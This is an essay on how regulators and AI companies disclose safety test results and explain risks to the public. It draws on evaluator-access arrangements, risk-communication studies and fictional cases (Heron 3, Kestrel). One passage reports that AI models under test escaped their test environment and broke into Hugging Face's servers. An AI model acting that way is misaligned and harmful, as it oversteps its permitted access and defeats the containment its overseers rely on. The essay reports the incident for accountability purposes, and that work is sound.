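The White House could combine these methods by publishing the framework with any classified thresholds blacked out. It could also state how many trusted partners there are and how it chooses them. Congress's auditors could then read the list of names and report whether the choices followed the criteria. This would address the suspicion of cronyism without telling attackers which hospitals have which tools.

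### What AI companies let evaluators publish

AI companies faced the same problem in late 2026, when they began to give outside evaluators much deeper access to their systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes how six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

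OpenAI chose more evaluators and agreed on a scope of work with each one. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat better for readers. The word "narrow" at least implies a limit, while a company could call almost any internal fact confidential. Wide access also lets evaluators follow a problem into areas nobody had planned to examine. OpenAI's approach has the advantage that four organisations are less likely than one to miss a problem, and an evaluator can in principle refuse a request for a delay, though it may agree if it wants to be invited back.

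A few more terms would make either arrangement more trustworthy. The evaluator should be free to say that the company removed something, roughly what kind of material it was, and whether the removal changes the report's conclusion. Delays should have a maximum length, and someone other than the company should settle disputes over what counts as narrow or confidential.

OpenAI has shown that a company can disclose a good deal about a serious security failure. In July 2026, AI models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, within about six weeks of the attack. On the same day, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy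 argues that evaluators still couldn't tell whether the government's secret framework tests for this kind of failure.

### Sorting the Heron 3 file

The fictional agency that suspended Heron 3 now has a file of test results, correspondence and warnings. It could sort the contents like this:

| Item in the file | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results for Heron 3 and three rival models | Publish | The suspension rests on them, and they don't help an attacker |
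| Test method and pass mark | Publish | Larkfield and other testers need them to check the result |
| Larkfield's written objections | Publish | Readers should see the other side in its own words |
| Inspectors' list of poorly protected water plants | Summarise | The number of plants shows that the risk is real; their names would give attackers targets |
| Larkfield's notes on how its filter works | Summarise | Readers need to know what kind of repair it is making, but competitors could copy the design |
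| Staff e-mails arguing about the suspension | Summarise | The arguments matter to the public; the names of junior staff don't |
| Wording of the prompts that defeat the safeguards | Delay | Other models may share the weakness, so their makers get 90 days to check after Larkfield's repair |
| The 200 test requests | Delay | The agency may use them again, and will publish the harmless ones when it retires the test |
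| Heron 3's 62 usable answers | Withhold | They contain instructions for attacking a water plant, which stay dangerous after the repair |
| Name of the researcher who reported the fault | Withhold | The public already knows that a university laboratory gave the warning |
| A foreign intelligence report on a group interested in water plants | Withhold | It would expose a source |

The intelligence report needs the most care. If the director suspended Heron 3 partly because of it, the director should say in the statement of reasons that secret evidence was a factor, and an outsider with security clearance should check whether that evidence supports the decision. If the director did not rely on the report, officials shouldn't hint at it later to make the suspension look better justified.

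Delaying the prompts could also go wrong, because Larkfield might never finish its repair and the 90 days would then never start. The agency could deal with this by setting a date, say a year after the suspension, on which its two outside reviewers must say publicly whether secrecy is still necessary.

The agency should then publish a list of everything it has held back. An entry for the answers might read:

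> Item 9 consists of 62 answers from Heron 3, which fill 118 pages. We are withholding all of them because they contain instructions for attacking a water plant. Our published result of 62 successes in 200 attempts comes from these pages. Two outside reviewers have read them and agree with our count. One reviewer thinks we could safely release 11 pages with the technical steps removed, and we will decide by 30 May.

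An entry like this takes a few minutes to write and shows readers how much is missing, which public claim depends on the missing material, and who has checked that claim. A journalist or a court can also use the reviewer's disagreement to request 11 specific pages.

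## Explaining the findings to the public

A list of withheld documents is useful to a journalist or a court, but most people want a single page saying what the government has decided and whether they should worry. They are unlikely to get that from the technical file, even when it is public. The FDA, for example, publishes its reviews of new drugs, which contain the trial results behind each approval. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, call these reviews "practically inaccessible" because they are typically hundreds of pages long and badly organised. Experiments on readers now provide fairly good guidance on how to present the numbers and uncertainties in such a file, but much less on what to leave out.

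### What comes first

A technical report usually explains its methods before its results, because specialists want to check how the testers worked. A summary for citizens should run almost backwards:

1. The decision: what has stopped or restarted, and from when. Many people will read no further.
2. The reason, in a sentence or two.
3. The size of the risk, in numbers, with something to compare it to.
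4. How sure the experts are, what they didn't test, and who disagreed.
5. What happens next, including anything the reader should do.
6. Where to find the full evidence and the list of what the agency has withheld.

Readers can't interpret a figure such as 4 in 1,000 until they know what is failing. Giving the reason before the numbers helps with this, although a frightening reason may affect how people read the numbers.

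### Numbers that readers can compare

An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. Over four years, 2.8 per cent of people had a stroke without the drug and 1.5 per cent had one with it. "Nearly half" is the relative reduction. The absolute reduction is 1.3 percentage points, or 13 fewer strokes per 1,000 people. Both are correct, but Schwartz and Woloshin cite several studies in which patients and doctors overestimated a drug's benefit when they saw only the relative figure. (Their own sentence about Lipitor accidentally swaps the people with and without the drug, a slip that would have been easier to spot in a table.)

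*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. The company behind lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, announced that the drug reduced patients' decline by 27 per cent compared with a placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. The press release included the 0.45 figure but didn't mention that the scale had 18 points, and news coverage adopted its framing. The drug also carried a 12.6 per cent risk of brain swelling.

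Schwartz and Woloshin's remedy is the drug facts box, a one-page table that shows how often each good and bad outcome happens with and without the drug. In 2009 they and a colleague published two randomised trials comparing advertisements that included these boxes with standard advertisements. The accompanying table combines their reported results with figures from HealthDay News and Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

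| What readers did | With facts boxes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better of two heartburn drugs | 68% | 31% |
| Recognised that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Recognised that the two drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Said correctly how much a heart drug reduced risk | 72% | 9% |

Without the box, 65 per cent of people overestimated the heart drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

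These are large effects, but the standard advertisements gave no figures for the drugs' benefits, so a well-written paragraph containing the same figures might have done as well as a table. The heartburn trial had only 231 participants, and almost a third of those who saw the boxes still chose the worse drug. Schwartz and Woloshin also owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded, which gave them a possible interest in the results.

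A short explanation can improve the box further. In a later trial with 2,944 people, some were given a box with a note that a drug that lowers cholesterol doesn't necessarily prevent heart attacks. Of the people given the note, 71 per cent chose the drug shown to prevent heart attacks, compared with 59 per cent of those without it. An AI agency has a similar point to explain when a model scores well on a test that only loosely resembles the real danger.

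Researchers disagree about whether to write risks as percentages ("0.4 per cent") or frequencies ("4 in 1,000"). A trial by Schwartz and Woloshin with 2,944 people found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages and frequencies together, and sometimes better. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial on statins and concludes that frequencies are probably the best choice. For risks below 1 per cent, frequencies seem preferable because they avoid decimals.

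Whichever format an agency chooses, it should keep the same denominator throughout. Readers can easily compare "4 in 1,000" with "1 in 1,000", but they have to do arithmetic to compare "1 in 250" with "1 in 1,000", and a hurried reader may think the second risk is bigger because 1,000 is the bigger number. *Communicating the Benefits and Harms of Colorectal Cancer Screening* examined 41 German leaflets and booklets, and only about a quarter kept to one denominator within a subject.

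Asking readers which version they trust won't show which format is best. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, vaccine-hesitant participants chose which of four messages they found most trustworthy. About 28 per cent chose the one that gave benefits and harms in absolute terms, and 29 per cent chose the one that gave only a relative benefit and left out the harms. Only 19 per cent chose a message that paired a relative benefit with absolute harms, which makes the benefit look large and the harms small. Participants were somewhat wary of these mismatched figures but not of the message that omitted the harms, which was the least informative.

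### One repair, three headlines

Heron 3 gave usable help in 31 per cent of attempts, which sounds alarming however an agency words it. Small rates are easier to distort. Kestrel, another invented example, is a service that copies people's voices. Its safeguard is supposed to stop people copying a voice without the owner's permission, because criminals use copied voices to ring families and ask for money. The agency suspended Kestrel when the safeguard failed in 4 of every 1,000 attempts. After a repair, it fails in 1 of every 1,000. People make about a million such attempts a day.

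| Headline | Impression it gives | Whom it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "Failures cut by 75 per cent" | The problem is nearly solved | Someone deciding whether Kestrel is safe, because a fall from 400 to 100 failures per 1,000 would get the same headline |
| "3 fewer failures per 1,000 attempts" | The repair hardly mattered | A legislator asking whether the suspension was worth it, who may not realise that this means 3,000 fewer copied voices a day |
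| "1,000 failures a day" | The safeguard barely works | A member of the public, who can't tell that it used to fail 4,000 times a day or that it now stops 999 attempts in 1,000 |

All three headlines are accurate. Kestrel's maker would choose the first, and its opponents would choose the last. The daily total is probably the most useful figure for the police, but it makes a popular service look worse than a leakier one with few users. It also counts copied voices rather than victims, and nobody knows how many of those copies lead to a theft.

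The agency can avoid most of these problems in two sentences, by giving the old and new rates with the same denominator and then the old and new daily totals.

### How sure the experts are

The best evidence suggests that agencies lose little trust when they express doubt as a range, although they often fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read an estimate about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One text said that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

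Across the three topics, people who saw only the estimate rated their trust in the number at 4.5 out of 7. Those who saw the range rated their trust at 4.3, which was not a significant difference, but those who read the vague sentence rated it at 3.5. Across all four experiments combined, the vague wording lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The vague wording also slightly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, while the range had almost no effect on it.

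The researchers then tested a numerical range on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" to a rate of 3.9 per cent made the figure seem less certain but didn't significantly change trust in it or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results when they showed COVID-19 figures to 10,519 people, although a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number itself.

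The vague sentence gave readers less information than the range, so they were arguably right to trust the number less. These experiments are stronger evidence against vagueness than against words in general. They also suggest that readers notice a range without paying much attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. An agency should therefore say what the range means for its decision, for example that even the worst figure in it would meet the limit.

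Some people will still take a range as a bad sign. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Words such as "likely" cause a different problem, because people think they understand them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the United Nations, gives each of its probability words a fixed meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked readers for the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each word could mean. Some readers could consult the IPCC's guide as they read. The table shows how many gave a range entirely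 within the official one.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Readers without the guide | Readers with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This measure is harsh, since most readers' ranges overlapped with the official one. The researchers had also reworded some sentences into confusing double negatives, such as "it is unlikely that there has not been" significant warming. But even with the guide available, about half of the readers gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the official one.

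A much larger study confirmed the pattern in 17 languages with almost 11,000 people. Fordham University reports that most of them took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70 per cent. Putting the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also recommends redefining the words to match how people normally use them. In British and Australian samples, this raised the share of correct readings from 26 to about 40 per cent, but part of that gain arises simply because the new definitions of the extreme terms cover wider ranges. Printing the number each time seems better.

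It also prevents confusion across institutions and languages. "Likely" means 66 to 100 per cent at the IPCC, 66 to 90 per cent at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 per cent at NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's words differed from the official meanings much more than British readers' did.

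Some words may also give a wrong impression of the experts. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports on a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which certain IPCC terms made people think that scientists were "divided" or that their predictions were implausible. An agency that means "our experts agree that this is improbable" would do well to say that the experts agree and to give the probability as a number.

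### Public summaries already in use

According to EMA's *European public assessment report*, EU law requires the agency to publish a "public-friendly overview" of every medicine it assesses for the whole EU market. These overviews are available in all the EU's official languages, but EMA publishes much of its technical information only in English. A Greek patient can therefore read the agency's conclusion in Greek but may need help to check the evidence behind it.

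Patients' representatives had reviewed earlier versions of these overviews for plain language before publication. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* reports that readers still had trouble finding and understanding the main messages when researchers tested the format. The researchers wrote new headings, used more bullet points, replaced technical words and split long sentences, and the revised version did well. People who read such documents regularly can easily miss what confuses a newcomer.

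Many people don't know the overviews exist. In an EMA survey, 44 per cent of patients and 67 per cent of healthcare professionals had heard of them. Awareness among the general public is probably lower, because people who answer the agency's surveys are likely to know the agency already. An agency that pauses a product should therefore put its summary where people will come across it, such as the product's login page.

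For AI, the closest equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), opens with a three-page executive summary and a one-page list of recent developments, followed by well over a hundred pages of detail. It is written mainly for policymakers, and members of the public would find parts of it difficult, although it explains most of its technical terms. Some of its comparisons are very clear. For example, it measures AI agents' ability by how long a programming task would take a person, and it reports that agents could reliably complete tasks of about half an hour. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so a summary of AI test results needs a date at the top.

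The executive summary is less helpful on uncertainty. It says that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, but it gives no probabilities. Readers can't tell whether the experts consider all three equally likely, though the experts may be unable to narrow this down. The report says that specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups took part in its review, but it doesn't mention any tests on ordinary readers.

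Randomised trials support only one of these formats, the drug facts box. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote in 2013 that the FDA wanted another three to five years to study the evidence. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still urging regulators to put benefits and harms side by side.

### A complete summary

Suppose the agency tested Kestrel 10,000 times before the repair and counted 40 failures, then tested it 10,000 times after the repair and counted 10. Its summary of the decision to lift the suspension could look like this entirely fictional example.

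> The Technology Safety Agency will allow Kestrel, a service that copies people's voices, to reopen on 14 September. Kestrel must keep its new safeguard switched on. We suspended it because too many people could copy someone's voice without permission, and criminals use copied voices to trick families into sending money. Before the repair, 4 in every 1,000 attempts to copy a voice without permission succeeded. Now 1 in every 1,000 does. People make about a million such attempts a day, so about 1,000 copies still get through daily, down from 4,000. The new daily figure could be anywhere from 500 to 1,800, which is below our limit of 2,000. We tested only in English and Spanish, and we don't know how many copies criminals use. One of our five advisers wanted to wait for tests in more languages. If a relative rings and asks for money, we advise hanging up and calling them back on a number you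 know. We will test Kestrel again and publish the results by 15 January, and we will suspend it again if more than 2 in every 1,000 attempts succeed. The full report, the company's reply and a list of what we have withheld are on our website, and you can also ask for them at any public library.

The summary gives the agency's limit rather than calling Kestrel "safe", because "safe" would be the agency's judgement about how many copied voices people should tolerate. A reader who finds 1,000 copies a day unacceptable can then see what to object to. The range comes from the same kind of arithmetic as the limits for Heron 3, but the calculation appears only in the full report.

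### Informing or steering

A critic could object that any summary this short steers people, because the agency chose which facts to include and wants the public to accept its decision. It could have left out the dissenting adviser and the untested languages, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq left out doubts.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compares persuasive messages with balanced ones. In the British vaccine trial of April 2021, both kinds left people equally willing to get vaccinated. The second experiment, with 1,034 people, tested a persuasive message about building a nuclear power station against one that gave the pros and cons, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. Readers trusted the balanced message slightly more, at 4.9 out of 7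 against 4.7, but those who read the persuasive one supported the power station more. A government that cares only about winning support for its policy therefore has a reason to persuade, even if it loses a little trust.

A one-sided message may lose the most trust among the people whom the government most needs to convince. As in the vaccine trial, the balanced message gained trust mainly among sceptics. These were short online studies, though, and the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which additions helped.

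Accurate numbers can also sway people. Wang and colleagues describe mock drug advertisements that prominently showed how often severe side effects occurred. People who saw them were less interested in the drug and also thought it worked less well, although the rate of side effects alone doesn't show how well a drug works. Presenting benefits and harms together should reduce this effect.

Any summary an agency writes will influence its readers. Publishing only the full report wouldn't solve this, because most people would then get their summary from the company, a campaign group or a newspaper. An agency can more realistically aim for a summary that leads people to roughly the views they would form if they had time to study the evidence. For an important decision, it can test this by giving one group the summary and another group a weekend with the full report and experts from both sides.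 If 80 per cent of the first group would reopen Kestrel but only half of the second group would, the summary is probably slanted.

The agency can also run a cheaper check by sending a draft to the company and to the company's fiercest critic, and asking each what is unfair or missing. It needn't accept every change, but it should rewrite any sentence that both sides complain about.

### Testing a summary on readers

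Software can estimate how easy a text is to read. The widely used Flesch score is:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores on the readability formula mean easier reading. Kerr and colleagues' two vaccine messages scored 57 and 60, although the balanced one was nearly twice as long as the other. A writer can use the formula to find long sentences, but a sentence would get the same score if the number in it were wrong. Wang and colleagues caution that a text can look simple and still fail to convey what matters.

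The alternative is to watch people use the text. Under EU rules, companies consult patients about the leaflets in medicine packets, and one way to do so is a user test. EUPATI, which trains patients in how companies develop medicines, explains that readers should be able to locate important information, understand it and act on it. For the Kestrel summary, a tester could ask:

| Question | Correct answer | What wrong answers would suggest |
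|---|---|---|
| Can people use Kestrel now? | Yes, from 14 September | The decision isn't prominent enough |
| How many attempts in 1,000 succeed now? | 1 | Readers are mixing up the old and new figures |
| Could the true daily total be 1,500? | Yes | Readers ignore the range |
| Has the agency proved that Kestrel works in French? | No | The gaps in testing are too easy to miss |
| Your son rings and asks for money. What do you do? | Hang up and call him back | The advice is unclear or too far down |
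| What would make the agency suspend Kestrel again? | More than 2 successes in 1,000 attempts | The condition needs its own line |

Ten readers are enough to find most serious problems in a summary. If a sentence confuses 30 per cent of the public, the chance that it confuses at least one of ten randomly chosen readers is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If it confuses only 10 per cent, the chance is 65 per cent. The agency should therefore fix the problems it finds and test the new version on ten more people. The readers should include people who rarely read official documents and people who read the summary in translation.

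To choose between two versions, the agency needs a larger test that randomly assigns each reader to one of them. Wang and colleagues point out that an online survey is good enough and needn't cost much. With about 350 readers per version, the agency would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60 to 70 per cent. It should pick the version that more people understand, even if the other wins more support for the decision.

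Readers can't tell what a summary leaves out, so somebody also has to compare it with the full report. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* lists the facts about a drug's benefits that matter to patients, then systematically checks whether the public summaries and leaflets contained what the regulators' scientific reports said. Someone who didn't write the summary could do the same for Kestrel in an afternoon, starting with the doubts the testers recorded.

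In an emergency, an agency may not have time to test its explanation with the public before publishing it. It can prepare by testing a template in advance, using an old or invented case. When an emergency comes, staff then only have to fill in the facts and show the page to a few colleagues from another department. The agency can test the published text over the following week and use the next update to clarify whatever people misunderstood.
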